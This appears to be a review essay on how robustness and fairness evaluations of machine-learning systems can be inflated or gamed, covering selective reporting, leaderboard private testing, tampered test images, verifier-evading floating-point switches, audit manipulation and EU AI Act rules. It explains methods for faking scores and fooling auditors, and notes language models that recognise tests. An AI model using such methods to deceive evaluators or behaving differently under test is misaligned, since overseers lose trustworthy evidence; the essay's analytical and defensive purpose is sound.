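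The survey covers 74 papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured robustness, fairness or a similar requirement. Of these, 62 tried to improve the metric and 48 studied how doing so affected other metrics. But 59 gave no advice on how to use the metric during development, and only one made a concrete recommendation for improving the system as a whole. The papers were among the most cited in their fields, so they may not be representative of less cited work. The counts show that researchers rarely explained how to avoid overfitting, but not how often it happened.

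The mechanism here is Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C were useful because they stood in for countless others. If developers had not tailored a model to them, a good score suggested that the model would cope with other corruptions too. Once developers choose their training for its effect on those 15, part of the score reflects that choice. The size of that part varies. It was most of the gain for Patch Gaussian but less than half for AugMix.

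### Training for a known hazard

An engineer could object that this criticism treats sensible preparation as a fault. If a car will drive in fog, its developer should train it on fog, and a hospital about to buy a new scanner should want a system trained on that scanner's images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about their own field, noting that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect some labelled cartoons.

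The objection is right, and the evidence from ImageNet-C supports it. Training on one alteration also helps with similar-looking ones, and the broadest methods still removed many errors on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues recommend training on some kinds of corruption and holding back different kinds for the final test, as with any other data. A developer can then prepare a system for known hazards and still find out how it handles others.

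The mistake is to claim more robustness than the test covered. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing under attacks with a budget of 0.1. Its robust accuracy was 72.98% at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2. The network can fairly be described as "73% accurate under this attack at a budget of 0.1", which may be all that a particular use requires. Calling it "robust to attack" would be an overstatement, because it misclassified more than nine in ten pictures when the budget was doubled.

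## Trying many evaluations and reporting the best

A developer who chooses a sensible metric, a strong attack and realistic conditions can still inflate a robustness score by running many evaluations and publishing only the best result. Every score depends partly on luck, because a different set of test images would have given a slightly different score. The highest of many scores is therefore usually inflated by good luck.

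In statistics, this practice is called p-hacking. Researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, and report only that one. They often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose they separately test whether each of 20 foods affects blood pressure, and none does. The chance that at least one food appears to have a significant effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they publish only that result, readers have no reason to doubt it.

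The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each food would have to meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%. Readers can apply it only if they know how many tests there were.

### Three hundred scores from one system

Suppose a developer can choose among five accuracy metrics, four kinds of perturbation, three severities and five training runs that differ only in their random starting point. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 300 possible scores. Producing them takes only 60 test runs, because the developer can calculate all five metrics from the same answers.

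Many of the 300 scores differ for real reasons, such as fog being harder than noise. To see the effect of luck alone, suppose that 20 scores all have a true value of 70% and that each comes from its own 1,000 test items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in one score, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4 percentage points.

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the developer can expect to report about 72.7%, which is 2.7 points too high. The expected excess is 1.7 points with five scores and about 4.2 with 300. Using four times as many test items halves the expected excess.

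In practice the scores are rarely independent, because similar models answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For the best of 20, it falls from 2.7 points to 1.9 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.9 at a correlation of 0.9.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies this reasoning to developers who privately test several versions of a language model. In its examples, a developer who picks the best of 27 related versions needs as strong a result as if they had picked the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

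The correlation between versions is easy to get wrong. For five versions of a small Qwen model, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but 0.46 when they averaged the two test scores. The smaller test had less than a tenth of the questions but caused most of the random variation in the average, and the versions agreed less on it. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in the larger test, instead of questions, as the random sample. An outsider who doesn't know how similar the hidden versions are can therefore give only a range for the effect of selection.

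### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff describe two kinds of fairness hacking. In one, intra-metric fairness hacking, the developer keeps one fairness metric but adds or removes attributes, such as age or sex, that define the groups being compared. They simulated an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone, and they assigned 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes to 100 imaginary people. By chance, the algorithm looked biased on some of the attributes.

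A developer can do the equivalent in robustness by keeping the accuracy metric but changing the list of perturbations. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on each of eight kinds of corruption and 40% on each of two others, fog and motion blur. Its average over all ten is 72%, but a developer who leaves out fog and blur can report 80%. The omission hides a real weakness, so the higher score isn't just due to luck.

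In inter-metric fairness hacking, the developer keeps the same attribute and searches for a favourable metric. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a US health survey to predict how much medical care people would use, then compared its results by race. Of 12 metrics, four indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Robustness results can also depend on the metric. In the screening test with 1,000 people, accuracy stayed at 95% on the perturbed data while recall fell by 60 points.

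A larger sample or a Bonferroni correction doesn't solve this problem, because each metric may be correctly measuring something different. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the algorithm far more accurate for one group than for the other, and three metrics still showed no bias.

Fairness hacking also differs from ordinary p-hacking because a company may want a result that is *not* significant. In the health survey, the racial gap on one metric was 12.1 points, which was significant on its own but not after a correction for testing all 134 attributes in the data. A company could test many irrelevant attributes and use the correction to dismiss a gap that matters.

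The same could happen with robustness. If accuracy falls from 90% on 100 clean images to 83% on 100 different, perturbed images, the drop is not statistically significant. A developer could truthfully report "no significant loss of accuracy" because the test was too small to detect a drop of that size.

### D-hacking

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking", or d-hacking, for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, when that fairness may not carry over to actual use. D-hacking can be deliberate or accidental.

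They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to reduce the gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, and the gap in the one split where logistic regression did best.

| Type of model | Average over ten divisions | Selected division |
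|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 |
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair on average, but a developer who published only the results from the selected division could present it as the fairest. The same happened with German credit data, where logistic regression had the largest average gap (9.22 points) but a gap of only 0.80 points in its best division.

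Black and colleagues also tested the effect of a change in population by training models on data from the county that contains Boston and testing them on a more rural area nearby. For logistic regression, the gap between men and women grew from 8.69 to 30.63 points, while accuracy rose from 81.89% to 91.82%. A robustness test based on accuracy would have recorded an improvement. In a similar test on income data, the model that was fairest in California ranked third of four for fairness in Tennessee.

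These small demonstrations show that a single favourable test set can reverse a ranking even when nobody has tampered with the data. They aren't evidence that any lender has reported results selectively.

### X-hacking

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations of a model's predictions that use SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features to show how much each contributed. Several models can be about equally accurate while relying on different features, so someone who wants to claim that a feature such as race hardly mattered can have a computer search for an accurate model whose SHAP values support the claim.

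Sharma and colleagues trained a standard baseline model on each of 23 datasets. They then ran an automated search for models that were at least as accurate but gave less weight to the baseline's most important features. For 15 of the datasets, the search took less than an hour to find a model in which the baseline's top feature was no longer among the top three. For 14 of these, it took less than six minutes.

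In a longer experiment, the search had 12 hours to reduce the importance of 92 features, four from each dataset. It found no acceptable model for 20 of them. For most features, a search that learned from its earlier attempts was about three times as fast as random sampling. Features were easier to manipulate when other features contained the same information. If all features are independent, changing the explanation reduces the model's accuracy.

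A developer could similarly search for a model that keeps its clean accuracy and scores well on a particular robustness test. If the test used a weak attack, the developer might choose a model with masked gradients and never notice. But searching for a robust model is also ordinary engineering, and a stronger attack or new data can show whether the gain is real.

### Which parts of the analogy have been tested

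Research on robustness directly supports three of the four comparisons.

| Practice | Equivalent in robustness | Evidence from robustness research |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out attributes | Leaving out perturbations | Without two of ten corruptions, Patch Gaussian's gain would have been 0.2 points instead of 1.1 |
| Switching fairness metrics | Switching robustness metrics | Changing the clean test reversed the ranking of models trained on captioned images and on ImageNet |
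| Choosing a model on a favourable sample | Tuning a model on the test domain | Tuning only the new method this way would have created an 18-point gain on Colored MNIST |
| Automated search for an explanation | Automated search for a robustness score | Apparently none |

The evidence shows that these choices can change a robustness result, but it doesn't show how often developers exploit them. Searching for a favorable robustness result may also be slower than X-hacking, because running a strong attack on every candidate model can take far longer than calculating SHAP values.

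### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers trying many versions and publishing one comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Users of the website put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. The ratings measure users' preferences, not robustness, so this case is evidence about leaderboards in general.

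For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected data from the site between January and March 2025 and identified ten private variants from Google and 27 that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Counting the site's separate leaderboard for vision models raised Meta's total to 43. Developers could see how their variants scored without having to publish the results.

The team measured the advantage by entering two identical copies of one of its own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a gap of this size can easily arise by chance, but a developer who keeps the higher score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

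The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about six points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to add close to 100 points.

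Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the disputed simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is fair, but a variant can be better at winning votes on one site without being better in general. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result may not apply to the live site.

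Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena was defending its own leaderboard.

Arena has since changed its rules. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) marked the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The rules Arena (2026) published in April apply a similar label to any model tested anonymously before its release. New votes remove the effect of luck on a score, but not the advantage of tailoring a model to the site's users. Developers may still test several variants privately, and only they receive the results.

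### Selection without hidden tests

A leaderboard can overstate its winner's score even if every developer enters only one model, because the leader is probably one of the luckier entrants. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks, ranked the models on each sample and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high.

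On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two leaders, which both scored 79.2%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The new record holders may still have been better, but such small gains are weak evidence of it. To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

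Repeated testing can also leak information about a test even if its questions stay secret, because developers learn from each score which changes help. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

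### How common it is, and how often deliberate

Nobody appears to have measured how often developers report only their best robustness results. This is hard to measure mainly because discarded runs usually leave no public record. The Arena figures cover one site for three months, and Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

Weak evidence for a claim doesn't show that results were secretly selected either. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even without any correction for private variants. Yang and Chen don't claim that any developer tested models in secret.

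There is better evidence that researchers report results in ways that would allow them to select favourable ones. In one survey of robustness papers, more than half gave results for only one perturbation budget, and in another, most claims of record performance relied on average certified radius alone. Some researchers may have chosen the most favourable figure, but others probably followed the custom in their field.

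Intent is harder still to establish. In the most famous case that Meding and Hagendorff discuss, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Meding and Hagendorff write that they cannot say whether either side chose its metric to mislead.

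The Llama 4 case is partly clearer because Meta deliberately customised its entry for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have disclosed the customisation more clearly. But Arena described the problem as a difference over how to interpret its policy, so the statement doesn't establish that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

Selection can also happen without anyone noticing. A researcher who gets a poor robustness score may check the code, find a mistake and rerun the test, but see no reason to check after a good score. Although each correction is honest, mistakes that lower the score get fixed more often than mistakes that raise it.

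## Tampering with the test data or the audit

A robustness score can be wrong even when the metric is sensible and the developer reports every run. Someone may have altered the test data, the system the auditor examined may differ from the one people use, or the company may have given the auditor answers that other users don't get. Researchers have shown in experiments that all three can work. Real cases are harder to find, and the best-documented one doesn't concern robustness.

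### Test images that hide mistakes

An image that a classifier gets wrong can be altered slightly so that the classifier gets it right. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, call the altered image a hypocritical example. In symbols, f(x) ≠ y but f(x′) = y, with x′ within the budget ε of x. To find x′, a program runs the same search as an ordinary attack but follows the gradient towards a smaller error instead of a larger one.

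They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. Its accuracy on clean test images was 9.8%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. After they changed the test images by up to 8/255 per colour value, its accuracy rose to 100%. A properly trained ResNet-18 rose from 94.4% to 100%, so accuracy on the altered images could not be used to distinguish the good model from the useless one. An untrained network rose from 8.5% to 82.6%.

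Whoever does this needs the correct labels, a copy of the model and a way to alter the images before the test. A developer who supplies the test set has all three. Tao and colleagues also imagine outsiders who plant altered images online for testers to collect, or who pose as road cleaners to alter a stop sign on a test route for self-driving cars. These scenarios are less convincing because an outsider would rarely have a copy of the model, and the paper leaves open whether images altered for one model also help another.

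The countermeasures were training methods that make a model's answers harder to change. With adversarial training, ResNet-18 had a real accuracy of 84.08% and an apparent accuracy of 96.92%. Tampering could still hide about four fifths of its mistakes, and the training had lowered its real accuracy by ten points. A method designed for this threat gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to tampering. Another type of network guaranteed that nearly half of its mistakes could not be hidden by any tampering within the budget, but it did worse in the actual tests.

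All of these methods require the developer to train the model differently, so they could not protect a buyer from a dishonest developer. They could still protect an honest developer from a saboteur.

### Faking robust accuracy

Tao and colleagues left open whether someone could fake a test of robustness to attack in the same way. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-Faced Attacks*, showed that it is possible. A two-faced example is a test image altered so that the model still gets it right after the tester attacks it. A program makes one in three steps:

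1. Find the attack that does the most damage to the image in its current form.
2. Adjust the alteration to reduce the model's error under that attack.
3. Repeat both steps, keeping the alteration and the attack each within the budget.

The alteration moves the image further from the point where the model would change its answer, so an attack with the usual budget often can't reach that point.

An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a real robust accuracy of 51.72% on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. On two-faced examples, its robust accuracy appeared to be 82.81%, almost as high as its ordinary accuracy of 83.97%. The fault was in the images, so a stronger attack would not have exposed it. One of the attacks Zhou and colleagues tried lowered the real figure to 48.60%, but the apparent figure was still 77.39%.

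Tampering can also change how models rank. Eight published models from RobustBench had real robust accuracies between 46.87% and 68.59%, but tampering made them appear to be between 81.71% and 90.16%. The model with the fourth-highest real robust accuracy ranked first in the tampered results.

These results are for a tamperer who has both the trained model and the test set. The table shows how much the effect depends on the model, again on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

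| Model under test | Images altered to suit | Real robust accuracy | Apparent robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | The same model | 51.72% | 82.81% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | A different, larger network | 51.72% | 71.62% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | The same model | 0.00% | 0.02% |

Someone without the exact model could therefore train a substitute and still get much of the effect. The last row suggests that it is easier to exaggerate a model's robustness than to make a model with none look robust. In one exception, an ordinarily trained model went from 9% to 53% on photographs of house numbers under a different measure of the size of a change.

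As a countermeasure, Zhou and colleagues trained with a larger perturbation budget than the one used in the test. Their detailed results are labelled CIFAR-10 but match their figures for the harder CIFAR-100. In these results, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 20/255 narrowed the gap between real and apparent robust accuracy from 26 points to nine. But ordinary accuracy fell from 56.5% to 35.3%, and apparent robust accuracy was still almost equal to it. The gap narrowed mainly because the model classified fewer images correctly to begin with, so there were fewer fragile correct answers that could appear robust.

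There appears to be no published case of anyone using hypocritical or two-faced examples in a real evaluation. A developer who controls the test data also has simpler options, such as leaving out difficult images. But if the developer altered images instead, a person checking the pictures and labels would probably notice nothing wrong. The developer would lose the opportunity to tamper with the images if an independent tester supplied them.

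### A verified system that changes in use

Even with sound test data, an auditor may approve a system that behaves differently once a customer installs it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated this for formal verification in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A proof of robustness describes a network that calculates with exact numbers, but a real computer rounds them, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In a common number format with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds down to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

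A malicious developer can use this difference as a hidden switch. The network classifies inputs correctly in theory and on most computers, but gives wrong answers where the hardware or software performs the additions in a particular order. Every verifier the team tested gave wrong results for networks of this kind. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding errors can invalidate a proof of robustness. The newer attack goes further because the developer can change the network's behaviour in any way.

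The developer would have to design the network and know a good deal about the customer's computers. Making the proof more precise wouldn't help, since the installed network would still round numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that a proof should cover the installed version, which takes much more computation. They mention number formats with a known limit on rounding error as a possible solution.

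### Special answers for the auditor

A company can also change only what the auditor sees, without altering the system or the data. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, define audit manipulation as a platform deliberately changing its answers to a regulator, but not to other users, to pass the audit. Advance notice of an audit makes this easier.

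The closest real case is Meta's handling of scam advertisements, described in a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and republished by Carrier Management (2025). Meta knew that Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library to see how well it was dealing with scams. Its staff identified the popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months the searches found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none on the last four days. Japan did not introduce the advertiser checks that Meta had feared.

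Meta says this was not misleading because it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions protected some users, but the regulators were treating their search results as a sample of all advertisements, and such a sample is no longer representative once a company cleans it up more thoroughly than its other advertisements.

With an AI system, very few special answers may be enough. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum for an audit that compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision:

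changed answers ≥ (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group.

With 200 people in each group, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes two changed answers out of 400.

### When private knowledge exposes manipulation

An auditor can look for manipulation by comparing the company's answers with those a competent system would give. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this fails if the company knows the auditor's standard of comparison, for instance because it comes from a public dataset. The company can then pick answers that look both fair and plausible.

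The auditor does better with a private set of cases whose right answers they know. They can set a limit on mistakes and treat any company that exceeds it as dishonest. Suppose the set contains 100 people from each of two groups, and the right answer is "yes" for 60 in one group and 40 in the other. A company that wants to show equal rates has to give at least 20 wrong answers, or 10% of the total. If the auditor tolerates a 12% error rate, the company has room for only four other mistakes and will probably get caught. If the auditor tolerates 25%, the company has room for 30 other mistakes.

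Detection therefore depends on how unequal the right answers are between the two groups and how many mistakes an honest system might make. If the right answers already favour both groups equally, a company can fake equality without adding mistakes, and the calculated chance of detection is zero. The calculation assumes that an honest company never exceeds the limit on mistakes and that every model within that limit is equally likely.

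In simulated audits, the companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The team then based the limit on the error rate of the best model it could train, and varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions. The gap that a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four set-ups, in which the model had to recognise whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling. This task is easy, so an honest company's model makes few mistakes and the limit can be strict. In the other three, which included predicting from census data whether someone had a job, companies could still hide some of the gap even with 5,000 questions.

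Godinot and colleagues instead hide the auditor's questions from the company. The company has to answer a large set of cases and commit to its answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to look up some of those answers without revealing which ones. The auditor also includes a few check questions for which they already know the system's normal answer, perhaps from asking it earlier as an ordinary customer.

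The team calculated the chance of catching a company that wants to hide half of its gap. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, with race as the attribute, hiding the check questions raised this chance from 68% to 90% with 50 questions and from 11% to 21% with five. On a collection of social media posts in which the smaller group was only 8% of the total, the chance was below 3% even with 50 questions.

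The chance roughly doubles because a company that knows the questions needs to remove only half of the gap, while one that doesn't know them must remove all of it to guard against an unlucky sample. The company still knows the larger set, so it can change its answers throughout it.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that auditors need the training data and code to detect that a developer has edited a model's parameters by hand, because questioning the model can't reveal it. Even with both, auditors can't tell that the developer picked a flattering model from many candidates, because rerunning the code reproduces the chosen model.

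### From fairness audits to robustness tests

A company that recognises the auditor's inputs can cheat on a robustness audit, whatever the metric, by treating those inputs differently from others. Blurred benchmark photographs and well-known attack prompts are easy to recognise. If the score is the share of 1,000 altered images that a classifier gets right, the company can hide a five-percentage-point shortfall by correcting 50 wrong answers.

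Checking for extra mistakes would not catch faked robustness, however. The fairness measure in these audits ignores whether answers are right, so a company that manipulates it often has to add mistakes. A company that fakes robustness has to replace wrong answers with right ones, which makes its system look better on the auditor's private set. Keeping the right answers private is still useful because the company can't look them up and would have to get them another way, such as by passing difficult images to a person. Check questions should work for robustness too, since they compare the answers the auditor gets with those an ordinary customer gets.

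Godinot and colleagues expect their method to work for other metrics, as long as the auditor can calculate how much one answer affects the score. That is simple for perturbed accuracy on a fixed set of images. It is much harder for an adaptive attack that chooses each input after seeing the previous answer, because the company has to answer the whole set in advance.

A system that detects and blocks suspicious inputs for everyone is more robust. Doing so only for the auditor is manipulation, because it makes the system look more robust without protecting other users.

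### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently under test even if its developer did not arrange for it to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models can tell tests from real use at rates well above chance. *SayDo* (2026) is a safety benchmark in which language models control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but suspicion did not appear to affect the outcomes systematically.

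## What the EU AI Act leaves to the provider

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. High-risk systems include those that help decide university admissions or check creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves most decisions about measuring robustness to the provider, whoever develops a system and places it on the market, so two providers can test similar systems in very different ways and both claim to comply.

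### What Article 15 requires

The requirement is in Article 15. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, the current text has five paragraphs:

1. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
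3. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs distort what it learns next.
5. Systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must cover tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

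None of the paragraphs contains a number, a named metric or a list of perturbations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that EU product laws usually state only the result a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards. In its request for standards, the Commission describes accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, not as the share of correct answers.

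Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as explaining what "appropriate" means for robustness, although "appropriate" sounds weaker. Providers still do not have to achieve the highest robustness anyone could. They may take account of the state of the art, balance robustness against the Act's other requirements and accept some remaining risk.

The Act doesn't define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues suggest it could mean low variance in accuracy or robustness over time, but add that how low it must be depends on the context.

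### Robustness and cybersecurity

In machine learning, "robustness" covers both natural changes and deliberate attacks. Nolte and colleagues show that the Act separates the two, placing unintended disruption under robustness in paragraph 4 and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. A scanner upgrade that lowers an image classifier's accuracy is therefore a robustness problem, while an image altered to fool the classifier is a cybersecurity problem.

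A provider could truthfully say a system meets the Act's robustness requirement after testing it only with noise and new equipment. A buyer who knows the term "robustness" from machine learning might think the system also withstands attacks.

The separation isn't complete, because one of the Act's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) still includes resistance to attack under "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues think this wording is left over from the 2019 ethics guidelines that the Act builds on. The older EU Cybersecurity Act also complicates the distinction, since its definition of a cyber threat includes accidents. A certificate under that law can count as evidence of cybersecurity under the AI Act, even though the two laws use the word differently.

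The Act also seems to set a stricter standard for faults than for attacks, since it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues consider this reasonable because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over an attacker's actions.

### Documentation and self-assessment

The provider has to explain its choices in technical documentation. Under Annex IV of the Act, this must state which metrics the provider used, why they suit the system, the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for particular groups of people. It must also include test logs and dated, signed test reports. An authority that reads the documentation may therefore find poor results that the provider left out of its advertising. Customers normally see only the instructions for use, which must state the accuracy metrics and,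 under Article 13, the level of robustness.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor existing standards say which metric suits which use, or what a good justification looks like. In most cases, the provider also assesses whether its own system complies. An outside body must assess some systems, probably including apps that detect melanoma, because they are medical devices. National authorities monitor systems after their release and will be able to impose fines of up to €15 million.

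A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) illustrates how much the provider decides. AESIA tells providers to choose the most appropriate robustness metric for the system's purpose and risks. In one example, the provider of a system that detects false complaints tests it by randomly changing 5% of the words in each complaint. Another provider could have chosen 2% or 10%, or tested spelling mistakes instead. In a second example, the design team for a system that helps decide promotions sets its own pass marks.

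Under the guide, a provider whose system isn't robust enough goes back a stage, for example to add metrics, rethink the experiments or change how it collects the data. It repeats the process until the system reaches the goal. Some of this is ordinary engineering, since the first version of a test may be badly designed. But a provider that redesigns the test after every poor score is likely to stop at a test that is too lenient or that the system passed by luck. The guide tells providers to record their results, so an inspector could later find out how many attempts there were.

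Some providers may not have the information they need to justify their choices. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment systems that use another company's language model to read and score applications. The company that sells the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, but it may not be able to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer.

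### Four choices in a test for melanoma

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and setting a pass mark. Their main example is melanoma detection, including the app advertised as 99.8% accurate.

The table shows how much the choices matter by comparing two invented apps with a program that always answers "no melanoma". In this example, 10,000 people take a test and 20 of them have melanoma.

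| System | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 18 of 20 | 500 | 95.0% | 90% | 3.5% |
| App B | 12 of 20 | 48 | 99.4% | 60% | 20% |
| Always "no melanoma" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | Undefined |

The first choice left to the provider is the metric. Plain accuracy ranks the useless program first and the app that finds the most melanomas last. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a news report whose headline gives the claim as 99.8% accuracy "in ruling out cancer". If that means the share of all-clear answers that were right, it is hardly more informative than plain accuracy, because app A would score 99.98%, app B 99.92% and the useless program 99.80%.

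A provider could instead count a missed melanoma as several times as bad as a false alarm. The useless program scores best if that multiple is below four, app B if it is between four and about 75, and app A if it is higher. No experiment can determine the right multiple, because choosing it means weighing a late cancer diagnosis against unnecessary appointments and worry. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that even putting such harms on one scale is ethically controversial.

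A provider that uses several metrics must also decide how to balance them. One common method is the F-score, a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

A larger β gives recall more influence. App B scores higher with β = 5 (0.56 to 0.46), but app A scores higher with β = 10 (0.72 to 0.59). Few readers could tell from β how many missed melanomas the provider had decided to accept. Separate figures for precision and recall would show this. Annex IV requires separate accuracy figures for groups of people, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find no explicit requirement to report different metrics separately.

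The third choice is how to measure the app's performance, which depends on the test data. A provider may have the right proportions of women and of Black patients in its test data but too few Black women to notice that the app works badly for them. It also has to decide whether to include photographs from different cameras and what to do with several photographs of the same patient. Keeping a patient's photographs together, in either the training data or the test data, gives a better idea of how the app will perform on new patients.

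The size of the test can be misleading too. Although 10,000 people took part, App A's recall of 90% is based on only 20 melanomas, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

The provider's last choice is the pass mark. An app that replaces check-ups by a dermatologist should do better than dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner might be useful with a lower score. The provider still has to decide whether to compare the app with an average dermatologist or the best one, and how to treat uncertainty. If the pass mark for recall were 85%, app A would pass on its measured score, but its true recall could easily be below 85%.

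The provider faces the same choices when testing robustness on perturbed data. Suppose a new camera causes app A to find only nine of the 20 melanomas and to raise 250 false alarms instead of 500. Its recall halves, from 90% to 45%, but its accuracy rises from 95.0% to 97.4%. If the provider had declared plain accuracy as its metric, the app would look better with the new camera.

### Missing standards and later deadlines

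Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical details that Article 15 leaves out. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. Providers don't have to use them, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to comply, and public authorities have to prove otherwise. A lenient robustness standard would therefore make it harder to challenge a score that overstates a system's robustness.

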